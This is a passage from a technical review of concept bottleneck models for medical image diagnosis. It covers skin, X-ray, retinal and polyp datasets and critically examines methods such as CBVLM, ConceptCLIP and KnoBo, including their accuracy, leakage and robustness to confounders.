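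Training the image-text model on medical data does not always help either. Replacing CLIP with BiomedCLIP, which learned from biomedical images and text, lowered AdaCBM's accuracy on skin lesions with ten phrases per class from 82.8 to 67.8 per cent, hardly better than always answering "mole".

### Skin results from 2026

*Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares LaBo with bottlenecks trained on experts' concept labels. It uses Derm7pt, a set of dermoscopic images labelled with the signs of the seven-point checklist. LaBo had a higher F1 score for diagnosis than a standard CBM (0.798 against 0.762) but a lower AUC (0.836 against 0.885). F1 is calculated at a single cutoff and AUC over all cutoffs, so LaBo was better at that one cutoff but worse over the whole range. The two methods are roughly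 level, because the test set has only 101 images and the stated uncertainty on each AUC is 0.04.

Models with similar diagnostic accuracy may not give similar explanations. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) cites evidence that concepts from image-text models can be substantially less accurate than concepts learned from labels. Wu's own system, UniCon, keeps the expert labels and adds text written by a language model. For each state of a concept, such as an atypical pigment network, the model writes a description, synonyms, borderline cases and a counter-example, which is a sign that looks similar but has a different cause. Similarity to the counter-example lowers the score. UniCon's concept predictor can therefore use evidence against a finding, while LaBo's label predictor has no such evidence against a disease.

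Other researchers have stopped asking a language model to guess the concepts in advance. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) points out that a generated list may predict the diagnosis poorly or describe things that a model cannot learn from the images, and that developers then add unnamed units to recover accuracy. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) reverse LaBo's order of work, and they include a seven-class set of dermoscopic images in their tests. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the image features into thousands of separate patterns. They then add patterns to the bottleneck one at a time, choosing whichever best explains the cases where the bottleneck still disagrees with a black-box classifier. Software proposes names only at the end, and it can test them by editing images to see whether a pattern follows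 colour, say, or shape. Across their datasets, the method needed about a tenth as many concepts as earlier label-free bottlenecks. A dermatologist could check a few dozen names but hardly LaBo's 350 phrases, and Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check the names.

Concepts named after a classifier is trained can still miss what doctors look for. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) used BiomedCLIP to name the concepts behind a classifier trained on HAM10000, this time keeping all photographs of a lesion in the same split. It then mapped where each concept lay in the image. For most lesion types, the concepts fell on the border and the surrounding skin. "Irregular shape" and "skin irregularity" formed a ring around a mole, and "fluid filled" encircled a vascular lesion instead of covering it. Basal cell carcinoma was the main exception. An irregular border is a real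 warning sign, but doctors also look for features such as a pigment network or a blue-whitish veil, which lie inside the lesion, where few of the named concepts fell.

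## Vision-language models that score clinical features from a few examples

LaBo and AdaCBM score a concept by comparing two vectors. A large vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text in reply, so a developer can instead ask it whether a photograph shows a blue-whitish veil. *CBVLM* (Patrício, Rio-Torto and colleagues, 2025) uses such questions for diagnosis. The model answers one question per concept, then chooses a diagnosis from a prompt that includes those answers. The system needs no training for the task because it relies on what the model has already learned and on a few solved examples placed before each question, a technique called few-shot prompting.

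### One question for each sign

For each new image, CBVLM goes through four steps.

1. A separate network, MedImageInsight, turns the image into a vector and compares it with the vectors of the training images. The system retrieves the n most similar ones, where n is 0, 1, 2 or 4.
2. The model receives a prompt for each concept. It opens with a short description written by ChatGPT, such as "an opaque, bluish-white area" for the veil. The retrieved images follow with their correct answers, and then comes the question about the new image. The model has to choose "present" or "absent", or one of three options for signs such as the pigment network (absent, typical or atypical).
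3. The last prompt repeats all the descriptions, lists the model's answers and offers a choice of diagnoses. The retrieved cases appear again, this time with their true concepts and true diagnosis.
4. A program looks for the letter of an option in each reply. If it finds none, a second language model tries to interpret the reply, and if that fails too, the answer counts as unknown.

An image with 22 concepts therefore takes 23 questions. Adding a concept means writing one more question, whereas Koh's model would need new labels and retraining.

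Answers in words also leave little room for leakage, because "absent" cannot carry the difference between a score of 0.30 and one of 0.35. But in CBVLM, information about the image can still reach the diagnosis in two other ways. First, the model may receive the image itself in the last step. The formula for that step includes the image, and Patrício's team write that the model considers both image and concepts, although the diagnosis prompts they print have no place marked for an image. Second, the system picks examples that look similar to the new image, so a lesion that looks like four known melanomas gets a prompt containing four cases with the answer "melanoma". The model could copy that answer whatever the concepts are. With examples in the prompt, CBVLM is therefore not a strict concept bottleneck, even if the last step never receives the image.

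### Results on skin, lungs and eyes

The team tested 12 freely available models, eight general and four medical, on four collections.

| Dataset | Images | Diagnosis | Concepts | Training / test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt | Dermoscopy | Melanoma or mole | 5 | 346 / 320 |
| SkinCon | Skin photographs | Malignant or benign | 22 | 2,582 / 554 |
| CORDA | Chest X-rays | Covid-19 or not | 11 | 967 / 392 |
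| DDR | Photographs of the retina | Five grades of diabetic eye disease | 4 | 817 / 404 |

A classifier trained on other chest X-rays produced the concept labels for CORDA, so concept accuracy on that dataset measures agreement with the classifier rather than with radiologists.

The next table gives balanced accuracy in per cent for the best CBVLM combination on each dataset. Random guessing would score 50, or 20 for diagnosis on DDR. CLAT is a trained concept-based network designed for retinal disease.

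| | Derm7pt | SkinCon | CORDA | DDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts, standard CBM | 75.7 | 72.8 | 76.2 | 59.1 |
| Concepts, CLAT | 66.7 | 62.6 | 70.8 | 76.6 |
| Concepts, CBVLM | 70.2 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 82.7 |
| Diagnosis, standard CBM | 74.0 | 50.0 | 70.8 | 23.6 |
| Diagnosis, CLAT | 79.7 | 68.2 | 75.6 | 78.9 |
| Diagnosis, best black box | 83.2 | 80.3 | 80.0 | 39.1 |
| Diagnosis, CBVLM | 85.4 | 85.6 | 77.7 | 66.7 |

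These are good results for a system that nobody trained on the task, but they do not support the paper's claim that CBVLM "consistently outperforms" CBMs and supervised methods. The standard CBM detected the Derm7pt concepts better, a black box was more accurate on CORDA, and CLAT led by 12 points on DDR. (On DDR, CBVLM had the higher F1 score, 84.4 against 72.8. The two measures can disagree if F1 gives more weight to the commonest grade, and about half of the DDR images show no disease.)

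CBVLM's largest gains are over a standard CBM that had failed to learn. Patrício and colleagues report that CBVLM beat this CBM by 40 points of F1 on SkinCon and 63 on DDR. On SkinCon, the CBM detected the concepts fairly well but its diagnoses were no better than guesses, which suggests a problem in training its label predictor. The smaller gains may be partly luck. For each dataset, the team report CBVLM's best result from up to 48 combinations of model and number of examples, but they did not select the trained baselines this way. On Derm7pt, CBVLM leads the best black box by about two points, roughly the standard error for a test set with 101 melanomas.

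More examples generally helped. With four examples instead of none, four of the models improved by more than 15 per cent at detecting concepts. Without examples, general models did better than medical ones. They did worse with one or two examples and better again with four, perhaps because they can handle longer prompts. In diagnosis, when the prompt contained examples, the medical models' average F1 scores were higher by 5 to 26 points, depending on the dataset. Rare signs remained hard to detect. No model found "pleural other", a catch-all for unusual changes in the lining of the lung, which appears in only four CORDA images.

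This method needs more labels than "four examples" suggests, because it chooses four for each test image from a labelled collection. *CBVLM* also tests the method with only a tenth of each collection, and the best models still detected concepts better than the CBM on every dataset except Derm7pt. For DDR, a tenth is about 82 images and 330 concept labels. For SkinCon, it is about 258 images and 5,700 labels, which is still a lot of work for a dermatologist. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning with Class-Level Priors for Interpretable Medical Diagnosis* (2025) lists CBVLM among the methods that still depend on concept labels.

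### Do the stated concepts help?

Patrício and colleagues found that including the concept answers in the prompt raised balanced accuracy and F1. However, they tested this only in prompts without examples, and all the best results used two or four examples. The examples may already supply most of what the concepts add. A simple check would be to predict the most common diagnosis among the retrieved images, without the language model, but the baselines do not include this.

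The same group's *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* offers a cleaner comparison because it uses two separate models. An image-text model scores each concept by cosine similarity, and concepts that score above a threshold are listed as present. A language model then uses the list to classify the image as "nevus" (mole) or "melanoma". When the prompt contains no examples, this is a true bottleneck, because the language model never receives the image.

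The table shows balanced accuracy on Derm7pt in per cent. In the first column of results, the image-text model skips the concepts and compares the image with the names of the two diagnoses. Mistral is a general language model and MMed a medical one.

| Image-text model | No concepts | Concepts, trained linear layer | Concepts, MMed | Concepts, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.2 | 64.5 | 37.0 | 54.2 |
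| BiomedCLIP | 65.9 | 53.0 | 46.3 | 44.5 |
| MONET | 71.8 | 73.1 | 60.5 | 67.9 |
| CBI-VLM | 77.6 | 70.2 | 52.1 | 55.4 |
| ExpLICD | 53.8 | 75.4 | 78.6 | 79.1 |

The paper's conclusion that the concept step improves accuracy is clearly true only of ExpLICD. For BiomedCLIP, MONET and CBI-VLM, going through concepts and a language model was less accurate than skipping the concepts. The paper also reports that its best combination beat a standard CBM on all three skin datasets. On Derm7pt, that combination reached 79.8 per cent with examples in the prompt, against a stated 77.6 for the CBM. But the CBM's stated sensitivity and specificity average 79.4, which would reduce the lead to 0.4 points.

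ExpLICD may perform well because of the form of its concepts. Its developers trained it on dermoscopic images with a fixed set of descriptions that resemble textbook accounts of each disease. In the paper's sample prompt, one item combines an atypical pigment network, irregular streaks and a blue-whitish veil. The mole to be diagnosed also has the same description, word for word, as the example mole. Choosing between such descriptions is close to choosing the diagnosis, so little of the diagnosis is left to the language model. This would explain why GPT-4 and the much smaller Mistral had identical sensitivity and specificity on Derm7pt when given ExpLICD's descriptions.

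### What a language model does to the second step

For four of the five image-text models in the table, a trained linear layer produced better diagnoses from the concepts than either language model did. The linear layer learns from labelled lesions how much weight to give each score, including scores that are usually wrong. A language model treats the listed concepts as correct and applies what it learned about melanoma from text.

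A language model that diagnoses from a list of concepts also applies a threshold that nobody chose. Given the same lists of Derm7pt concepts, scored by CBI-VLM, MMed identified 7 per cent of the melanomas and correctly cleared 97 per cent of the moles, while Mistral identified 99 per cent of the melanomas and cleared 12 per cent of the moles. With a linear label predictor, a clinic that wanted to miss fewer melanomas could raise the constant and see how many extra moles it would have to cut out. A language model that replies "A" or "B" has no such setting. The probability it assigns to each letter might be used to set a threshold, but Patrício and colleagues avoided this for CBVLM because earlier research had found that these probabilities can fail to match the answer a model writes.

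The team replaced all of MONET's concepts with the datasets' own labels to simulate a doctor's corrections. The table shows balanced accuracy before and after this change. PH², the third collection, has 200 dermoscopic images.

| Language model | PH² | Derm7pt | HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMed | 64.3 → 75.3 | 60.5 → 81.1 | 61.0 → 80.0 |
| Mistral | 67.2 → 73.4 | 67.9 → 72.6 | 53.5 → 58.0 |

Corrections helped in every case, so the diagnoses depend on the concepts to some extent. But after correction both language models have the same, correct list of concepts, and they still differ by 22 points on HAM10000. A dermatologist who had fixed every concept for Mistral would get diagnoses only slightly better than chance. Part of the improvement may come from the change of vocabulary, since MONET scored its own list of concepts and the corrections used each dataset's list. As in Koh's experiments,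 no doctor took part.

A dermatologist using a linear label predictor can see how much the veil contributed, as in the table for the invented lesion. If a language model predicts the label instead, she can delete "blue-whitish veil" from the text and ask again, which is easier than editing a number. She can then see whether the deletion changes the answer for this prompt, but she doesn't get a weight that holds for the next patient. The answer may also change with the wording or the order of the options.

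CBVLM does not force the diagnosis to follow from the concepts, so a study would have to test whether it does. The most direct test is to change one concept answer, keep the image and examples the same, and count how often the diagnosis changes. Another is to swap in the concept answers from a different patient. If the diagnosis usually stays the same, the model is relying on the image or the examples rather than the concept answers. Patrício and colleagues report neither test.

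The 12 models that the team used date from 2023 and 2024 and mostly have around 8 billion parameters, so their accuracy is a poor guide to that of larger, more recent models, which the team suggests trying next. A model that is better at reading images should give more accurate concept answers. But it should also be better at diagnosing directly from the image, so its list of signs could be correct and still have no effect on the diagnosis.

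### How well image-text models detect named signs

The two-step method works only if the image-text model can detect the concepts without training on concept labels (zero-shot detection). Liu, Lin and Tang (2026), in *Local–Global Aware Concept Bottleneck Models for Interpretable Image Classification*, explain that CLIP is poorly suited to this because it learned to match whole pictures with whole captions, so its image vector contains little about small regions. In their example with two bird photographs, concepts clearly visible in a picture never had a similarity score above 0.3, and absent concepts scored about the same. Applying a softmax adds another problem, because it turns the similarities into shares that sum to one, so only one concept can score high. Both problems matter for melanoma, which often has several signs at once, many of them covering only part of the lesion.

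Nie, He and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this with ConceptCLIP, which they describe in *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision-Language Pre-training*. They took 23 million images and captions from medical articles and used software to pick out the medical terms in each caption. They then trained the model to match each whole image with its caption and regions of the image with individual terms. The table gives the average AUC for detecting each dataset's concepts without training on them. The last column gives the AUC when a linear layer computes the diagnosis from ConceptCLIP's concept scores.

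| Dataset | CLIP | BiomedCLIP | ConceptCLIP | Diagnosis from ConceptCLIP's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt (dermoscopy) | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.69 | |
| SkinCon (skin photographs) | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| BrEaST (breast ultrasound) | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| LUNA16 (chest CT) | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| WBCAtt (white blood cells) | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.99 |

ConceptCLIP is the best of the three models on every dataset, and using image regions improved its concept detection. It is still weak. Given one chest CT scan with a sign and one without, it would score the scan with the sign higher only 59 times in 100.

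Blood cells are the most revealing case, because ConceptCLIP detects their features only a little better than chance, but a linear layer identifies the cell type almost perfectly from the same scores. BiomedCLIP's concept scores are also close to chance on average (0.52), and its AUC for cell type is 0.98. The linear layer must be using information in the scores other than the features they are named after, as happened with the random concepts of Schmalwasser and colleagues. Some scores may be consistently reversed, which would pull the average towards 0.5 but preserve the information, since a linear layer can give them negative weights. A doctor reading those scores would then think a feature was present when it was absent. Diagnoses so much more accurate than the concepts behind them are a reason to doubt the explanation, though Nie and colleagues present the diagnostic results as evidence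 that ConceptCLIP is interpretable.

Specialising in one part of medicine improves concept scores. MONET, whose training images all show skin, scores concepts better than CLIP. *DermFM-Zero* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranked dermoscopic images by each model's score for a sign and counted how many of the top 50 showed it. For streaks, the count was 11 with CLIP, 29 with MONET and 32 with the paper's own model, which was trained on over 4 million skin images and image-text pairs. For a pigment network, the counts were 26, 40 and 47. A model should be most reliable on its highest-scoring images, yet 21 of MONET's top 50 for streaks had none.

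The University of Washington's Allen School suggests that MONET's automatic annotations could let researchers build CBMs without manual concept labels. MONET's developers give it a more modest role in *Toward trustworthy medical AI via leveraging foundation models*, using it to inspect data and other models rather than to diagnose patients. When they ran it on over 70,000 dermoscopic images from a public archive, they found that the link between a concept and malignancy differed between image sources. Noisy scores are more useful for this purpose than for diagnosis, because errors unrelated to the source tend to average out over thousands of images, whereas one wrong score can change a patient's diagnosis.

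### Sixty-two unchecked concepts for polyps

*Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses an image-text model's scores as training labels. The system sorts bowel growths into conventional polyps, malignant polyps and sessile serrated lesions, which are flat, pale and easy to miss. Its 62 concepts, such as "mucus cap" and "disrupted vascular pattern", come from three classification systems that endoscopists use. The image-text model, BiomedCLIP, compares each concept with overlapping patches of the image, and the highest similarity becomes the label. A network then learns to predict the concept labels and the diagnosis together, as in Koh's joint training.

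On 508 images from one hospital, the CBM had an F1 score of 95.2 per cent and a black-box model with the same backbone had 95.0 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. No endoscopist checked the concept labels, and Ji and colleagues write that the scores are not validated clinical labels. BiomedCLIP's average AUC for concepts ranged from 0.52 to 0.69 across the five datasets that Nie's team tested, none of which shows the bowel, so there is little reason to assume that its labels for "mucus cap" are right.

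Several of the study's results suggest that the names matter little to the accuracy. With λ set to zero, so that the 62 units had no connection to their names, F1 was still 92.9 per cent. With a small λ, labels from ordinary CLIP, which had no special medical training, worked as well as labels from BiomedCLIP (both 93.8). Ji's team also set each concept to zero in turn. The largest drop in F1 was 0.8 points, about as much as F1 varied between test folds. They compare this with the way endoscopists weigh many features together. Such small drops would also be expected if 62 overlapping numbers all carried the same information about three classes, whatever their names.

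The data may also have made the task too easy. All the images of sessile serrated lesions measured 1,280 by 720 pixels, and all the others measured 1,920 by 1,080. The team resized every image to the same dimensions, but resizing can leave differences in sharpness, which a network could use to recognise sessile serrated lesions, the hardest type for doctors to identify. The team also had no patient identifiers, so pictures of one polyp may appear in both the training and test sets. An endoscopist could check whether the concept scores describe the polyps by labelling even a small sample of images.

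### Concepts found inside a skin model

The DermFM-Zero paper takes the opposite approach and draws the concepts from the model itself. It uses a sparse autoencoder, as AnyBottle does, names each discovered unit automatically with the matching text encoder, and trains a linear classifier on the units. On Derm7pt, this bottleneck separated melanomas from moles with an AUC of 0.939, against 0.947 for a linear probe on the same features. A fixed list of concepts chosen by experts did worse than the discovered units with DermFM-Zero, the strongest model, but better with MONET and CLIP (0.811 against 0.765 for MONET). The discovered units' advantage with DermFM-Zero is not evidence that their names are right, because units taken from a model's own features may simply pass more of the information in those features to the classifier.

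The weights looked clinically sensible. "Irregularity" and "black" counted towards melanoma, and "regular" and "tiny" counted against it. Yan and colleagues then took images containing rulers, purple pen marks or hair, found the five units that responded most strongly to each, and switched them off. AUC rose by 12 to 38 per cent without retraining. These artefacts had therefore been distorting the model's diagnoses, even though a dermatologist would have found little to worry about in its list of concepts.

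## KnoBo: features from medical literature, tested across hospitals and patient groups

People cannot see every misleading cue in a medical image, though a dermatologist can spot and ignore a ruler or a pen mark in a photograph. *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations* (Wu, Witschey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which pneumonia classifiers identified the hospital behind a chest X-ray more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If one hospital treats sicker patients, a network can learn to recognise its images and classify those patients as ill. The hospital is then a confounder, a factor that correlates with the disease in the training data without being a sign of it.

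KnoBo (Knowledge-enhanced Bottlenecks) is a CBM that takes its concepts from medical literature instead of choosing them using the training images. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) built it for chest X-rays and skin lesions in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, which has the same lead author as LaBo. They argue that image networks are inherently biased towards everyday photographs. On such photographs, a linear classifier reached 30.7 per cent accuracy using features from an untrained vision transformer (ViT), against 16.0 per cent using raw pixels. On X-rays, the untrained features did slightly worse than the pixels (50.6 against 53.2 per cent). This evidence is indirect, since developers normally start from trained networks, but it motivated the team to supply medical knowledge as text.

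### From PubMed to 150 yes-or-no questions

KnoBo builds one list of concepts for X-rays and another for skin.

1. A search program looks up each diagnosis in 5.5 million PubMed articles, split into 156.9 million passages, and returns the ten passages whose wording matches best.
2. GPT-4 turns the passages into yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the lesion have a waxy appearance?" Its instructions forbid the name of the disease, ask for questions that the image alone can answer, and require the sentence that supports each one.
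3. Each new question becomes a search query, and the loop continues until there are about 200. GPT-4 rejects duplicates, questions about things that an image cannot show, and questions with too few examples to learn from.
4. For each X-ray question, a smaller language model, Flan-T5, reads 2,000 radiology reports and decides whether each one implies "yes". Half are the reports closest in wording to the question and half are random.
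5. These answers become labels for the X-rays that go with the reports. A separate logistic regression for each question learns to predict the answer from the image vector x, as g_c(x) = σ(x · w_c), where σ is the logistic function. KnoBo keeps the 150 questions with the most accurate classifiers.
6. A linear label predictor learns the diagnosis from the 150 probabilities.

The image vectors come from a version of CLIP that the team trained further on medical images and text. Only the last step uses the labelled images for the diagnostic task.

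KnoBo lets a doctor trace any concept to its source, which LaBo does not. For example, in a version of the list built from textbooks, the question about a waxy appearance comes from a sentence about seborrhoeic keratosis in an exam guide. That sentence supports the claim that the sign is relevant, but not that KnoBo scores it accurately.

### A penalty for unexpected signs

The label predictor could still learn from confounded images that, say, an irregular border counts against cancer. To discourage this, a language model states in advance whether each concept should count for or against each diagnosis. Doctors could supply these signs too. Training then adds a penalty to the usual classification error:

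L_prior = (1 / (N · N_C)) Σ |tanh(w_{y,c}) − s_{y,c}|.

N is the number of diagnoses, N_C the number of concepts, and w_{y,c} the weight of concept c for diagnosis y. The expected sign s_{y,c} is +1 or −1. The tanh function maps each weight to a value between −1 and 1. The table gives the penalty for one weight that should be positive, before dividing by N · N_C.

| Weight w | tanh(w) | Penalty |
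|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.995 | 1.995 |
| −1 | −0.762 | 1.762 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.238 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

With two diagnoses and 150 concepts, the divisor is 300. Moving this weight from 0 to −1 therefore adds only 0.0025 to the training loss, while a coin-flip prediction has a loss of 0.69. Training on the images can easily reverse the language model's sign for one concept, but the added loss is larger if fitting a confounder would reverse dozens of signs at once.

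KnoBo's weights can be negative, so a white halo could count directly against melanoma, which was not possible in LaBo. But the expected sign is never zero, so the penalty pushes every weight away from zero, even those of concepts unrelated to the diagnosis.

### Ten tests that reverse the confounder

Yang's team built ten confounded tests with two classes each. In one skin test, every malignant lesion in the training set comes from one hospital and every benign lesion from another, with one hospital in Barcelona and the other in Vienna. The test set swaps the hospitals. The other four skin tests do the same with sex, age, body site and skin tone (light or dark). The five X-ray tests use sex, age, race, whether the patient stood or lay down, and which of two public collections supplied the image.

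A model that recognises only the confounder scores 100 per cent on held-out images with the original pairing (in-domain) and 0 per cent after the swap (out-of-domain), compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A model that uses only signs of disease should score about the same on both sets of images.

The next table gives average accuracy in per cent. "Ordinary" covers ten other datasets, five for each type of image, that the team split at random. LSL (language-shaped learning) retrains the image encoder on KnoBo's concept labels and then adds a linear classifier, with no bottleneck.

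| Model | X-ray, in-domain | X-ray, out-of-domain | X-ray, ordinary | Skin, in-domain | Skin, out-of-domain | Skin, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ViT | 96.7 | 17.0 | 70.2 | 95.6 | 47.6 | 84.3 |
| Linear probe | 95.2 | 30.7 | 73.8 | 91.9 | 52.1 | 82.8 |
| LSL | 86.9 | 55.1 | 67.0 | 88.9 | 59.1 | 77.2 |
| LaBo | 93.5 | 34.8 | 72.1 | 89.9 | 51.4 | 80.0 |
| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 | 86.0 | 70.5 | 78.1 |

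KnoBo has the highest out-of-domain accuracy for both types of image. On X-rays, it scores 41.8 points higher than the ViT and 28.1 points higher than the linear probe. The linear probe is the closer comparison because, like KnoBo, it leaves the encoder frozen. KnoBo's lower in-domain accuracy is not necessarily a fault, because a model can raise that score by using the confounder.

The drawback is clearer on the ordinary skin datasets, where KnoBo is 6.2 points less accurate than the ViT. The paper's overall score for skin, which gives the reversed tests a quarter of the weight, is 78.2 for KnoBo and 77.9 for the ViT. A clinic whose patients resemble those in the training data would do better with the ViT.

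The averages also hide large differences between confounders. These are the out-of-domain accuracies for each test.

| Confounder | Linear probe | LSL | LaBo | KnoBo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray: sex | 46.7 | 74.3 | 51.3 | 78.6 |
| X-ray: age | 11.4 | 53.8 | 14.4 | 38.8 |
| X-ray: position | 17.0 | 39.0 | 24.3 | 45.3 |
| X-ray: race | 71.4 | 76.4 | 69.2 | 79.0 |
| X-ray: collection | 6.8 | 31.8 | 14.9 | 52.3 |
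| Skin: sex | 69.7 | 78.3 | 69.3 | 79.7 |
| Skin: age | 60.7 | 66.0 | 61.0 | 67.7 |
| Skin: body site | 37.2 | 50.2 | 39.3 | 58.8 |
| Skin: colour | 65.8 | 73.1 | 78.9 | 75.8 |
| Skin: hospital | 27.1 | 27.9 | 8.6 | 77.5 |

KnoBo did worse than chance on the X-ray tests for age and position. On the age test, its accuracy fell from 88.8 per cent in-domain to 38.8 per cent after the swap, so its 150 scores must carry a lot of information about age. A radiologist who asked why the model had classified an older patient's clear X-ray as abnormal would get a list of clinical findings. But the patient's age could have produced the answer through those scores, in which case the explanation would be plausible but unfaithful.

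### How LaBo learned the hospital

On the two-hospital skin test, LaBo classified every in-domain image correctly but only 24 of the 280 test images after the swap. KnoBo got 217 right. LaBo's drop is probably due to how it chooses concepts.

LaBo ranks phrases higher when their similarity to the training images differs more between classes. Suppose the first hospital's camera gives skin a pink tint, and CLIP gives "pinkish background" an average similarity of 0.30 to the malignant images and 0.20 to the benign ones. If the averages for "irregular border" are 0.26 and 0.24, LaBo's discriminability score is −0.673 for the background and −0.692 for the border, so it ranks the background higher. The training set contains no benign lesions from the first hospital that could reveal the mistake. The label predictor then learns from the same images to associate pink with malignancy, and the swap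 reverses this association.

KnoBo's questions are chosen and its concept classifiers trained before these images are used, so the confounder can influence only the label predictor's weights. The concept list alone does not provide this protection. Yang's team also tested PCBM-h, a hybrid that adds a black-box predictor to a concept bottleneck, with KnoBo's questions. It scored 30.6 per cent out-of-domain on X-rays, almost the same as the linear probe's 30.7. The confounder could still influence the diagnosis through the black-box predictor, whatever the concepts were.

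This account does not explain every result. LaBo beat KnoBo on the test for skin colour, and KnoBo's average lead over LaBo on the skin tests shrinks from 19 points to about 8 when the two-hospital test is excluded.

### Literature, labels or the bottleneck?

The choice of literature made little difference, although the paper's title credits medical knowledge. The overall X-ray score was 73.7 with questions from PubMed, 72.9 with questions that GPT-4 wrote without any documents, and 72.4 with questions from textbooks, the lowest of the five sources. Wikipedia and StatPearls, a medical reference work, fell in between. On skin images, all five scored between 77.7 and 78.2. The paper gives no error ranges for these differences, which are small enough that another training run might reorder the sources.

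Removing other parts of the system had larger effects.

| Version | X-ray, out-of-domain | X-ray, ordinary | X-ray, overall | Skin, out-of-domain | Skin, ordinary | Skin, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full KnoBo | 58.8 | 73.1 | 73.7 | 70.5 | 78.1 | 78.2 |
| CLIP similarities instead of trained concept classifiers | 51.5 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 69.4 | 70.2 | 73.4 |
| No sign penalty | 48.1 | 73.6 | 71.7 | 69.1 | 78.4 | 78.1 |

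The trained concept classifiers matter most to the overall score. The sign penalty matters more for X-rays under the swap, where it adds 10.7 points but loses half a point on ordinary data. On skin images, removing either part lowers out-of-domain accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Each part may make up for the loss of the other, or the robustness may come from something else. Testing a version without both would help distinguish these explanations.

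Comparing KnoBo with LSL separates the effect of the concept labels from that of the bottleneck, much as the multitask model did in Koh's knee experiment. On X-rays, the labels alone raised out-of-domain accuracy from the linear probe's 30.7 per cent to 55.1, which is 24.4 points of KnoBo's 28.1-point gain. On the skin tests other than the two-hospital one, LSL averaged 66.9 per cent and KnoBo 70.5. Most of the robustness in these tests therefore came with the extra labels. KnoBo was also 6 points more accurate than LSL on ordinary X-rays, so the bottleneck was the better way to use the labels.

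When the confounder was the source of the image, KnoBo beat LSL by 20 points when the two X-ray collections swapped places and by 50 points when the two skin hospitals did. None of the questions in the list is about the look of a particular scanner or camera, so a bottleneck may discard much of that information. Age and position are harder to discard because they affect the clinical findings. For the same reason, a longer and more complete list of clinical signs might make the problem with age worse.

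Some of the questions may also restate the diagnosis. Atelectasis is the collapse of all or part of a lung. GPT-4 is not allowed to use the word "atelectasis", but the question it produced from a search for atelectasis is "Is there lung collapse?" Three of the five confounded X-ray tests ask a model to tell atelectasis from effusion. A classifier that has learned "lung collapse" from another hospital's reports can nearly do this without relying on the link between disease and patient group, which these tests reverse. That would explain why the concept labels help so much. The paper does not compare KnoBo with a classifier for atelectasis itself, trained on the same reports and applied unchanged. If such a classifier did as well as KnoBo, the robustness would have come from the other hospital's diagnostic labels.

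KnoBo does not need many labels. Using 100 reports per question instead of 2,000 lowered the overall X-ray score only from 73.7 to 72.1. Using GPT-4 to read the reports gave slightly worse X-ray results than using Flan-T5, which is much cheaper.

### What the medical students rejected

Two medical students rated 30 random questions from each list on a scale from 1 to 4. For the PubMed lists, they gave average scores of 3.70 (X-ray) and 3.83 (skin) for relevance to diagnosis, but only 2.77 and 3.20 for whether someone could check the answer on the image. They rated the questions that GPT-4 wrote without documents at least as relevant (3.83 and 3.93). Retrieval therefore gave the concepts a traceable source but did not raise the students' ratings of their relevance.

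The students found some questions irrelevant and others repetitive, such as separate questions about regular margins and irregular borders. The most serious faults were questions that no single image can answer, which GPT-4 was supposed to filter out. For example, "Can worsening consolidation be observed?" requires an earlier X-ray, and "Is there any change in the size of the lesion over time?" requires an earlier photograph.

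KnoBo can still train a classifier for such a question, because radiologists often compare a new X-ray with the last one and write the result in the report. The classifier receives only the new image, so to predict "worsening" it has to use something correlated with it, perhaps the severity of the disease or signs that the patient is in a hospital bed. Its score could predict the report's wording quite well without measuring change.

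The students also judged the top three images for four sample questions, and KnoBo's classifiers retrieved more correct images than CLIP did. This is encouraging, but four questions are very little evidence about 150 scores. Agreement with labels from reports is a weaker test of grounding than agreement with expert labels on the images, because a report can omit a visible sign or mention one seen on another scan.

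### An earlier test with radiologists' descriptions

In a simpler precursor to KnoBo, *Robust and Interpretable Medical Image Classifiers via Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for the visual signs of each chest disease, without retrieving documents. They used BioViL, a medical image-text model, to compare each sign with every region of the X-ray, and took the average similarity as the concept score. Only a linear label predictor needed training.

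On a reversed age test comparing patients aged 16 or younger with patients aged 70 or older, this system scored 50.7 per cent and a linear probe on BioViL's image features scored 9.4 per cent. The bottleneck kept the model from following age almost perfectly, as the probe did, but 50.7 per cent is no better than guessing between two classes. On a test with sex as the confounder, the system scored 79.6 per cent and the probe 71.6 per cent. Yang and colleagues object that the approach severely reduces in-domain accuracy.

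Two other bottlenecks with the same BioViL encoder did worse on the age test. One that learned to project image features onto concepts scored 32.9 per cent, and a post-hoc CBM with an extra black-box part scored 13.7 per cent. Like LaBo and PCBM-h, they allowed the confounded images to influence the model in more ways.

Yan's team also compared sources of concepts, including descriptions that radiologists had written for an earlier project. On the age test, accuracy was 50.7 per cent with GPT-4's concepts, 44.8 with the radiologists' and 38.5 with concepts that GPT-4 extracted from 100 real reports. On the ordinary version of the X-ray collection, the three accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other. A radiologist who reviewed the lists preferred GPT-4's for style and coverage.

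This is a weak test of what a radiologist can contribute, because no radiologist picked the concepts that should decide a diagnosis. The team drew 12 to 28 of the existing descriptions at random to match the length of GPT-4's list.

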